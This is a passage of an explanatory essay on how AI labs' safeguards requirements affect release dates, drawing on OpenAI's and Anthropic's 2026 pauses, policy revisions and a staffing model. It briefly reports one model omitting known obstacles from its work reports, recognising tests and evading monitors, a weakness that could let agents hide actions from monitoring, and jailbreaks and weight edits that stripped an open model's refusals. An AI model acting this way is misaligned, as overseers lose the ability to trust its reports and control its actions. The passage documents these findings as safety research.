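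By then OpenAI had tightened its isolation and monitoring, and it limited the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users. The model's own results were mixed. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. The model became less resistant to jailbreaks during development, and OpenAI partly offset this by changing which requests it refuses.

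Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents in detail, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. OpenAI seems to have required a new model to behave roughly as well overall as the one already on sale. GPT-6.1 failed that standard and GPT-6.2 passed it. This standard can stop the release of a model that behaves clearly worse, but it does not require alignment to improve as models become more dangerous.

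The next day, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but give it greater confidence to move forward safely. Each model now needs a safety review before it can advance from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Investors would hardly welcome slower releases for their own sake, but customers and governments might, so the statement was not purely against OpenAI's interest.

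The slowdown is hard to see from release dates alone. OpenAI went 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic went 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The slowdown mainly meant that OpenAI did not release the model that would have come between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's position also changed in the autumn. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier model development so that safety measures could keep up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. By the start of December, Anthropic had disclosed that it had delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incident.

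Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. A delay there can push back every later stage, whereas withholding a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, leaves the lab free to work on the next one. Amodei's campaign for a slower pace is the most likely reason for the six-week delay. If Anthropic fixed its length in advance, safeguards engineers could not have shortened it by working faster.

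In an essay on pacing AI development, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but not always. The six-week stop is more specific than these general claims, and it was longer than either of OpenAI's general pauses in training.

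An earlier delay at OpenAI also had little to do with building safeguards. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone could download. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. OpenAI released the model in early August, about three weeks later than planned. Classifiers on OpenAI's computers would not have helped, because users would run the model on their own.

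### Who ended the delays?

| Case | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, 2025 | Release | About three weeks | More safety tests |
| Long-running model, 2026 | Use by staff | Not published | New tests, alignment training and monitoring |
| After the July incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
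| OpenAI's largest run | Training | Up to about six weeks | New safety and security requirements in place |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release | At most 27 days after the warning | Stronger safeguards and a better-behaved model |
| After the September incident | Training, testing and use of tools | 11 days | A closed gap and tests of the repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Permanently | Replaced by GPT-6.2 |
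| Anthropic, 2026 | Pretraining | Six weeks | Not published |

In at least five of these eight cases, people building safeguards did the work that ended the delay. If they had been slower, OpenAI would presumably have waited longer, assuming it kept to its requirements. In the two general pauses and the hold on the largest run, their work brought forward the training of more capable models, not just a launch.

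But safeguards staff also helped cause some of these delays. The September pause began because a monitor raised an alert. Without the monitor, OpenAI might not have learned for some time that the agent had internet access, and training would have continued. GPT-6.1 would probably have gone on sale in October if nobody had tested whether it stayed within its instructions. Better monitoring or testing can therefore slow a lab down by finding a problem, and a quick repair speeds it up again. Often the same team does both, so its work can either delay a release or bring it forward.

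OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had examined its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

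## Would labs release the models anyway if the safeguards were not ready?

OpenAI's pauses show that a lab will sometimes wait for safeguards, but not whether it would have kept waiting if the repairs had taken a year. Safeguards work can speed up a release only if the lab would otherwise have waited. If the lab would have launched on schedule anyway, the work makes the launch less dangerous without changing its date.

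Most labs probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the safeguards will be ready L days after everything else, and the lab will wait at most W days before it waives or weakens the requirement. Then

delay to the release = the smaller of L and W

Suppose a lab will delay a model by at most 60 days to wait for safeguards. If the safeguards are 20 days late, each day the engineers save brings the release forward by a day. If the safeguards are 200 days late, the lab releases the model on day 60 without them. Finishing the safeguards on day 150 instead of day 200 wouldn't change the release date, but it would cut the time the model is on sale without finished safeguards from 140 days to 90.

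No lab publishes how likely it would be to release a model before its safeguards were ready, and its leaders may not know. The best evidence is how labs handled their own rules when a requirement was about to put them at a disadvantage.

### Three changes at Anthropic

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the promise added needless complexity because dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

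On the day Opus 4 came out, a freelance journalist accused Anthropic of abandoning the commitment without clearly telling the public. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that all changes needed the board's approval. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. This answers only part of the complaint, because the original commitment also covered tests that would warn of an approaching threshold, and the 2025 policy did not include them.

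Dropping the promise did not remove any protection from Opus 4, and Anthropic still had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. But Anthropic dropped the promise a few weeks before it would have applied for the first time.

The change of 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, directly narrowed a safeguard. Until then, the only attackers whom ASL-3 security explicitly did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a government. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a government. It argued that universal jailbreaks were a more likely danger than theft, and that too few employees could steal the model to affect the risk much. The second argument is weak, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model.

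Anthropic's explanation does not make clear whether its security would have met the earlier wording. If it clearly would have, the company had little reason to change the standard a week before the launch. Most likely, Anthropic narrowed this part of the requirement because it did not want to delay the launch until it could meet it. Protection against skilled insiders is slow to build, and Anthropic may have been right that the lack of it was a poor reason to hold up Opus 4. Either way, finishing that protection sooner would probably not have brought the release forward.

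The revision of February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It now promised to delay only in narrow circumstances that depend on its competitors. Anthropic explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act, and that the US government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth. The company also thought that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. RAND considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

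An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

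The old commitment was also weaker than many people believed, because a footnote contained an escape clause, which GovAI traces through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before the February revision, Anthropic started with strict requirements for future models and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker requirements and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

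Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He found Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. GovAI's two researchers also disliked the change at first, but they came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would not have kept, partly because they had already doubted it would ever pause.

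The critics are right that people had relied on the old promise. But Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had already built and dropped a requirement for safeguards that might have taken years to build, if they were possible. This is consistent with Anthropic being willing to wait weeks or months for safeguards, but not indefinitely. In April it added a statement that it might pause in other cases too, and five days later it announced it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, though no rule required it to.

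### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI says in the main text of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

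OpenAI reasons that a competitor's careless release raises the danger to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This reasoning has some merit, because refusing to help with a weapon in ChatGPT protects fewer people if anyone can download an unguarded model that gives the same help.

But OpenAI could easily stay more protective than a competitor with no safeguards, since almost any classifier would be enough. The condition about overall risk matters more, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The clause also covers Critical models, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) point out in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told them the clause meant that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, welcomed the openness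 but worried that companies would downgrade risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

A less conspicuous passage in the same framework may matter more. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and how strong those companies' safeguards are. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI formally using the clause.

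Google DeepMind and Anthropic, like OpenAI, consider what competitors do when they set their safeguard requirements, so a single careless release could weaken the requirements at all three labs. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's slows such a decline but doesn't prevent it, because the next lab can then use OpenAI's lowered safeguards as its benchmark.

A lab can also avoid a requirement by deciding that a model falls outside it. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week that it published the new framework, because it did not consider the model a frontier model. OpenAI omitted a report rather than a safeguard, but a lab could use the same reasoning to omit a safeguard.

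When OpenAI faced the choice in 2026, it tightened its rules. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds, with tougher safeguards for the later stages of training. The 2025 version said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update was finished. Anthropic had also not finished its ASL-4 rules in time, but unlike Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI stopped work while it finished its own. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

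The delay to Astra lasted weeks, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would have kept to its safeguard requirement for a year. Shortly before the delay, the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks, and divided the work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Russian technology site iXBT. The requirement evidently did not depend on having a separate team, but leaders may still find it easier to overrule safety staff who are scattered across the company.

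### A model anyone can download

In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April because of its hacking ability. On a test of attacks on the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

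GLM-5.3 also worked with human researchers to find several previously unknown browser flaws and combine them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two publicly known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

Zhipu had trained the model to refuse some dangerous requests, but fairly simple techniques got past the refusals. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the refusals by altering the weights, and the model could still do most of its normal work. Zhipu can't fix this in copies people already have, and classifiers on its servers can't screen requests to those copies. Safeguards on an open-weight model therefore have to withstand deliberate tampering by users.

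As Ahmed (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, these findings come from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours strict export controls on China, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on one set of browser exploits, which does not make it equal at everything. But the comparison suggests that withholding Mythos Preview kept at least some of its abilities from the public for only about four months.

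The tests showed GLM-5.3's abilities in isolated environments, not how attackers have used it. Its release doesn't seem to have led the American labs to drop their own safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both still restricted the most dangerous cyber abilities in the new models they released in November. OpenAI would have had to announce any use of its competitor clause, and it does not appear to have done so.

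This is encouraging, but it was an easy test. Astra is probably well ahead of GLM-5.3, so OpenAI could hardly have argued that a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model. Labs will be more tempted to release a model they are holding back if an open-weight model becomes as capable.

The Chinese government could restrict such releases. In July, analysts quoted in Shen (2026), *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, thought the government might tighten its rules on open-weight models as they approached the frontier. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 the following month, so any tightening came too late to affect that release.

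### What a lab risks by not waiting

California can seek $1 million from a lab for each breach of the lab's own framework. Even in May 2025, when Claude was earning about $2 billion a year, that was less than five hours' revenue. The scandal of a lawsuit would probably worry a lab more than the fine. A lab can also avoid a breach by changing its framework first, as Anthropic did with its security standard in 2025, before the law existed.

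Liability could cost a lab far more. If somebody used a model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could cite the lab's framework as evidence that the lab knew of the danger and considered certain precautions necessary. How courts would treat such evidence is uncertain. The risk of being sued gives labs a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

The White House has not added a binding requirement. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

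Officials have more power when they act directly, as they did when they forced Fable 5 off the market in June. A lab that launches without adequate safeguards now has to expect that the government may shut the model down, which makes waiting look more attractive. This threat works for models that run on a company's own computers, but export controls can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

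The government can also punish caution. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later, as Axios reported. Consumers then sent Anthropic's app to the top of Apple's download chart. So some customers reward a company for standing by its principles, but they are much more likely to notice a public fight with the Pentagon than a classifier that is ready on time. The customers who complained about Fable's interruptions, though, wanted fewer restrictions.

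Reputation also affects recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that when new recruits chose the company because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some candidates mention safety to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other labs to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. If Amodei is right, a lab that broke its rules would lose some of the people it competes hardest to hire.

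Current employees can make it harder to waive a requirement quietly. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its policy, and at least 200 of them see its unredacted risk reports. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could see these reports. Anthropic narrowed the group because it was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a problem.

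More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledge that no lab can realistically slow down alone. That is also the main argument a lab would use for not waiting until its safeguards were ready. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI made a similar point in late November when it proposed common thresholds, partly so that careful companies would not be commercially worse off.

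Anthropic has since gone further without such an agreement. On 30 November, eleven days after its stock market debut, it paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, and it also delayed training its next one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly. The company did this even though it had new shareholders and no rule required it, which is better evidence that it is willing to wait than anything in its policy. It is unclear how long it would wait if competitors pulled ahead.

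### Firm for weeks, soft for years

At Anthropic, the requirement for misuse classifiers on models past the first weapons threshold looks firm. The company has kept it through every revision, already has the classifiers and can extend them to a new model at modest cost. Its security requirements are less firm. Anthropic narrowed one of them just before it would have applied, and now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model. Building that stronger security will mostly make Anthropic's models safer without speeding up their release, unless Anthropic gains a clear lead or its competitors adopt the same standard.

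OpenAI's written rules allow it to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, but in 2026 it stopped training, delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1. I expect it would wait several weeks for a missing safeguard, and perhaps a few months. However, the break-in at Hugging Face had just embarrassed the company, and it might not wait as long in a year without such an incident.

Google DeepMind is harder to judge. Its framework lets it take competitors' safeguards into account for both misuse and security, and there is no well-documented case of it holding back a finished model for lack of a safeguard. Meta and xAI have signed the White House accord, but a voluntary promise of audits is weak evidence of whether either would delay a launch. Three of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in 2025 had not stated any conditions for halting a deployment.

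Zhipu released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that users could remove, so the lack of tamper-resistant safeguards evidently did not delay the release. A way to make refusals survive tampering would be unlikely to speed up Zhipu's next release, but it would make the released model considerably safer.

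## How much can one person's safeguards work change a release date?

At a lab that holds back finished models until their safeguards work, one more engineer probably brings a release forward by a few days at most. Often the effect is zero, because something else was holding up the release or because the lab would have gone ahead before the safeguards were ready. Other people in the same departments delay releases, and a few of them can change the date by much more than an engineer can.

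This reference's own simple model of the decision uses three quantities. Let C be the date when the AI model is ready in every respect except its safeguards, S the date when the safeguards are ready, and W, as before, the longest the lab will wait for them. Then

release date = max(C, min(S, C + W))

Once the model is ready, the lab releases it when the safeguards are ready or when it gives up waiting, whichever comes first. Faster safeguards work therefore brings the release forward only if S falls between C and C + W. The safeguards are then on the critical path, the set of tasks whose delay postpones the whole project. If S comes before C, the safeguards team has time to spare.

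### Forty people or forty-one

Suppose an AI model is ready at month 0, and work on its safeguards starts that day and takes 160 person-months (these numbers are invented). Forty people would finish in four months, and forty-one would finish in 160/41 = 3.9 months, about three days sooner. If the lab will wait however long the safeguards take, the extra person also moves the release about three days earlier.

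If the lab will instead wait only two months, it launches at month 2 with either team. By then 40 people have done 80 of the 160 person-months, or 50%, and 41 people have done 82, or 51.25%. The extra person doesn't change the launch date, but makes the safeguards slightly more complete at launch and cuts the time the model is on sale before they are finished by about three days. The share of work done is only a rough guide to protection, since a half-finished classifier might stop most attacks or hardly any.

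| Case | Release with 40 people | Release with 41 people | What the extra person changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab waits as long as necessary | Month 4 | Month 3.9 | Release about 3 days earlier |
| The lab waits at most two months | Month 2, with 50% of the work done | Month 2, with 51.25% done | Slightly more protection at launch |
| Work starts five months before the model is ready | Month 0 | Month 0 | About 3 more days to spare |

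Adding one person to a team of n shortens the time the work takes by a fraction 1/(n + 1), so an extra person makes a bigger difference on a small team. Four people would need four months to do 16 person-months of work, and a fifth person would save them 24 days.

Nobody knows C, S and W in advance. If there is a one-in-four chance that the release will have to wait for the safeguards, the forty-first person brings it forward by about 18 hours on average.

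Labs also try hard to keep safeguards from being the last thing finished before a release. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nick Joseph, then head of model training at Anthropic, said the company's policy put safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams", because missing safeguards would stop the company from earning revenue. The safety teams had to finish before a model reached a certain capability, rather than by a set date, and every week someone from one of them asked him when that would happen. A team that doesn't know when its deadline will fall has good reason to finish early. If it does, an extra team member makes it finish even earlier but doesn't change the release date.

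A lab can also change how much work the safeguards involve, as Anthropic did by launching Fable 5 with a crude biology classifier. If such a lab had one more engineer, it might launch on the same day but with somewhat fewer false positives. The example treats the 160 person-months as fixed, so it probably overstates the effect on release dates.

### When more people don't help

Dividing 160 by 41 assumes that the newcomer can take over an equal share of any task. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's February 2026 policy, gives reasons to doubt this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay presenting his own views. Protecting Claude against jailbreaks took much more than good classifiers. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply. Staff also had to handle complaints about false positives, judge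 requests for exemptions, and work with the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms so that they ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and reported to different managers. If a release is waiting for a partner company to install a classifier, another classifier engineer won't speed it up.

Some steps also have to happen in order. Testers can't attack a classifier until a working version exists, and engineers can't repair a weakness until somebody finds it. Nick Joseph said something similar about research on training, where people have to understand one experiment before they can design the next.

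People who join late can even slow a project down. Suppose the forty-first person arrives at month 3, with 40 person-months of work left, and spends a month learning the job while a colleague spends half their time helping. The team finishes about nine hours later than it would have without the newcomer. Software engineers call this Brooks's law, after Fred Brooks, who wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

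Experienced staff from elsewhere in the company need less training. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff by moving people from other teams. If a lab fills gaps this way, hiring one more safeguards engineer may only let a borrowed colleague return to their old job. The safeguards would be ready on the same day as without the hire, but if the colleague's old job was training models, the next model might be ready a little sooner. Anthropic has said only that the people came from "various teams", so it is unclear how much the moves slowed the development of new models.

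Individual effects vary widely around these averages. If one researcher finds a method that cuts the work from 160 person-months to 120, the other 40 people finish in three months instead of four. That researcher has moved S by a month, ten times as much as a typical forty-first employee would.

### If someone else had taken the job

The three-day figure compares a team of 41 with a team of 40. But if a candidate turns the job down, the lab will probably offer it to someone else. If that person would be 90% as productive, the candidate who accepts brings the release forward by only about seven hours.

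This argument, known as replaceability, has weaknesses. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives three. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The first-choice candidate may be much better than the second. And the person who would otherwise have taken the job is free to do useful work elsewhere.

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* estimates that when someone enters a field where people strongly prefer to work, employment there rises by perhaps 0.5 to 1 jobs. The increase is close to 1 if the employer hires everyone who meets a certain standard. If one person's joining adds half a person to the team of 40 on average, the release comes about a day and a half earlier. However, the estimate is for fields such as charity, and it may not apply to safeguards engineers because they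 may have many well-paid alternatives in the rest of the AI industry.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) calls the replaceability argument weak for AI companies in particular. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, and safety jobs can be especially hard to fill because they require a lot of skill and often years of experience. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), an advertisement for people to build misuse classifiers, is consistent with such a shortage. Anthropic first posted it in October 2025 with a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 and was still updating it in August 2026. But a growing team may use the same advertisement to hire many people, so this doesn't prove that the job stayed empty.

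The third weakness matters for the industry as a whole. In 2025, the new head of Anthropic's Safeguards team, who had worked on similar problems at Google DeepMind, advertised for colleagues in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. A move like his can make safeguards ready earlier at one lab and later at another, so its effect on Anthropic's release dates would overstate its effect on the industry's. But he also wrote that Anthropic's practices had influenced him at Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic planned to keep publishing its safeguards research. A published method could move S earlier at several labs.

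Replaceability reduces both the protection one person adds and any speeding up they cause, so it doesn't show which effect is larger. If someone else would have done 90% of the work, the person who takes the job is responsible for only about a tenth of each effect. 80,000 Hours adds that people who think a job is harmful have a strong moral reason not to do it, even if someone else would.

### Engineers who build the safeguards

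People in safeguards departments have very different effects on a release. In the table, "earlier" and "later" describe the dates C and S, and "longer" and "shorter" describe W.

| Job | C, model otherwise ready | S, safeguards ready | W, longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier engineer | Little effect | Earlier | Little effect |
| Security engineer | Later if controls slow research; earlier if training was waiting for them | Earlier | Little effect |
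| Red-teamer | Little effect | Later after finding a flaw; earlier if testing was the holdup | Longer if the findings make a waiver harder to defend |
| Capability evaluator | Earlier if tests become faster | Later after finding a danger; earlier after giving advance warning or ruling the danger out | Longer if the evidence of danger is strong |
| Misuse investigator | Little effect | Either way, mostly for later models | Longer if real cases make a waiver harder to defend |
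| Author or enforcer of the framework | Little direct effect | Later with a higher standard; earlier with a lower one or better coordination | Either way |

The classifier engineer is the simplest case. According to Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Safeguards Research*, a job advertisement from after the launch of Claude Opus 4, models like Claude Opus 4 "simply couldn't be deployed" without the team's safety systems, and the engineer's work will determine whether Anthropic can release its next generation of models. Advertisements make jobs sound decisive, and in 2025 Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to launch with cruder measures. But if an engineer who builds a required classifier moves S at all, they certainly move it earlier.

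Part of the job has no effect on S. The people who build Anthropic's misuse classifiers also look for attacks spread over many conversations, work on users' wellbeing, and defend AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Unless a release depends on this work, doing it faster makes the product safer without changing the release date.

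Security engineers can affect both S and C. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Security* describes someone who makes sure security teams meet the company's policy commitments "on aggressive timelines". This person also weighs security controls against "research velocity", which implies that some controls slow researchers down. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet, for example, might help meet a condition for releasing a model but also delay that model.

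When a lab's rule covers training, though, finishing the security work can bring C forward. In a case like OpenAI's largest run in August 2026, a security engineer who saves three days can bring forward the whole course of training. Safeguards work probably has the most potential to speed up AI development in these cases.

Even required security work doesn't always change the release date. Much of Anthropic's effort on ASL-3 security went into limiting how fast data could leave its systems. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some staff thought the standard included protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and others thought it did not. Karnofsky considers protection against these employees unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably meets the easier version of the standard, which leaves them out, even without the limits on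 data. If he is right, and the easier version was the condition for releasing Opus 4, the engineers who built those limits made theft harder without bringing the release forward.

### Testers and investigators

Red-teamers attack a lab's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Nick Joseph said in 2024 that if red-teamers could get a model to give dangerous help, Anthropic would keep the model in-house until its protections had improved. Suppose a red-teamer finds a flaw that takes 20 person-months to repair. If the lab is willing to wait, the release is delayed by the two weeks the team of 40 needs to fix it, which is five times as long as the forty-first engineer saves.

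But a lab also needs test results to show that its safeguards work. If the classifier is finished and the lab is waiting for those results before release, a faster tester brings S forward. One person can have both effects, since Anthropic's advertisement for classifier engineers includes research on automated red-teaming.

Testing continues after release. When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic opened a new programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor those reports around the clock. The people doing this work can't change a launch date that has passed, but they may prevent another withdrawal if they find a serious flaw before attackers or the government do.

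Capability evaluators test the AI model rather than its safeguards. Anthropic's job ad for *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* says the engineer's code "determines whether models with unprecedented capabilities get released". If an evaluator shows that a model is well below the threshold for stronger safeguards, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4, the release doesn't have to wait for them. If the evaluator finds that the model is above the threshold, or can't rule it out, the release has to wait until those safeguards are in place, which may take months.

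Faster tests can also make the model itself ready sooner. The advertisement mentions an analysis system that cut evaluation time from days to minutes. Anthropic had to run some tests of Claude 3 partway through training, and according to Nick Joseph it planned them carefully so that training would not have to stop and wait for results. But good tests need people who can get the best performance out of a model. Anthropic's capabilities teams put a lot of work into its tests, which may have left them less time for the next model.

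Giving advance warning may be the most effective way for evaluators to move a release date. Heaton's *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (February 2025) describes colleagues who work out how a model could cause catastrophic harm, test for the necessary abilities and predict when they might emerge. In the example with 40 people, starting the safeguards two months earlier moves S from month 4 to month 2. Without the early start, the lab would need 80 people to finish by month 2. A single good forecast could therefore save as much time as adding 40 engineers, provided that the lab acts on it.

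Evaluators also have to resist pressure. Anthropic's old policy could force a pause when a model crossed a higher threshold. Under that policy, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. An evaluator who gives in to such pressure could bring a release forward by months, far more than any engineer could by working faster.

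Misuse investigators mostly work on models already in use, so they have little effect on those models' release dates. Anthropic's job posting for a *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* seeks someone to detect and disrupt attempts to use Claude for malware, influence operations and other attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company used what they learned to strengthen its safeguards. An investigator may discover a kind of attack that the next model's safeguards will have to stop, which moves S later. Records of the attack can also give engineers realistic examples for training a classifier, which moves S earlier.

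### People in charge of the rules

Some of the people who run safety frameworks are there to keep launches on schedule. OpenAI wants its *Program Manager, Safety* to "streamline our safety review process" and track risks, safeguards and decisions before each launch. If reviewers are slow or have overlooked a requirement, this person can move S earlier without building any safeguard.

Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, an advertisement from about July 2026, describes a similar job with more emphasis on enforcement. The manager has to confirm before each launch that the model meets the policy, and report gaps early enough for others to fix them. Launches were becoming more frequent, and Anthropic wanted someone who could "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic" when launch dates and safety obligations conflict. Holding the line makes W longer, but being pragmatic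 could shorten it. In January, Anthropic had advertised an earlier version of the job for someone who would enjoy balancing work to reduce catastrophic risks against "staying on the frontier of AI development".

OpenAI combined several of these jobs in one. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 it offered $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness. According to OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, this person would oversee both the tests for dangerous capabilities and the design of safeguards, update the framework, and make sure that test results informed launch decisions. This person could therefore move S in either direction and also influence W.

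Changing how long a lab is willing to wait (W) can matter much more than adding an engineer. Suppose the lab with 40 safeguards staff would wait two months, and somebody persuades its leaders to wait three. The release moves back about 30 days, and the team finishes 75% of the work before launch instead of 50%. A forty-first engineer would save at most three days. But if the lab was already willing to wait five months, persuading it to wait six changes nothing, because the safeguards are ready after four.

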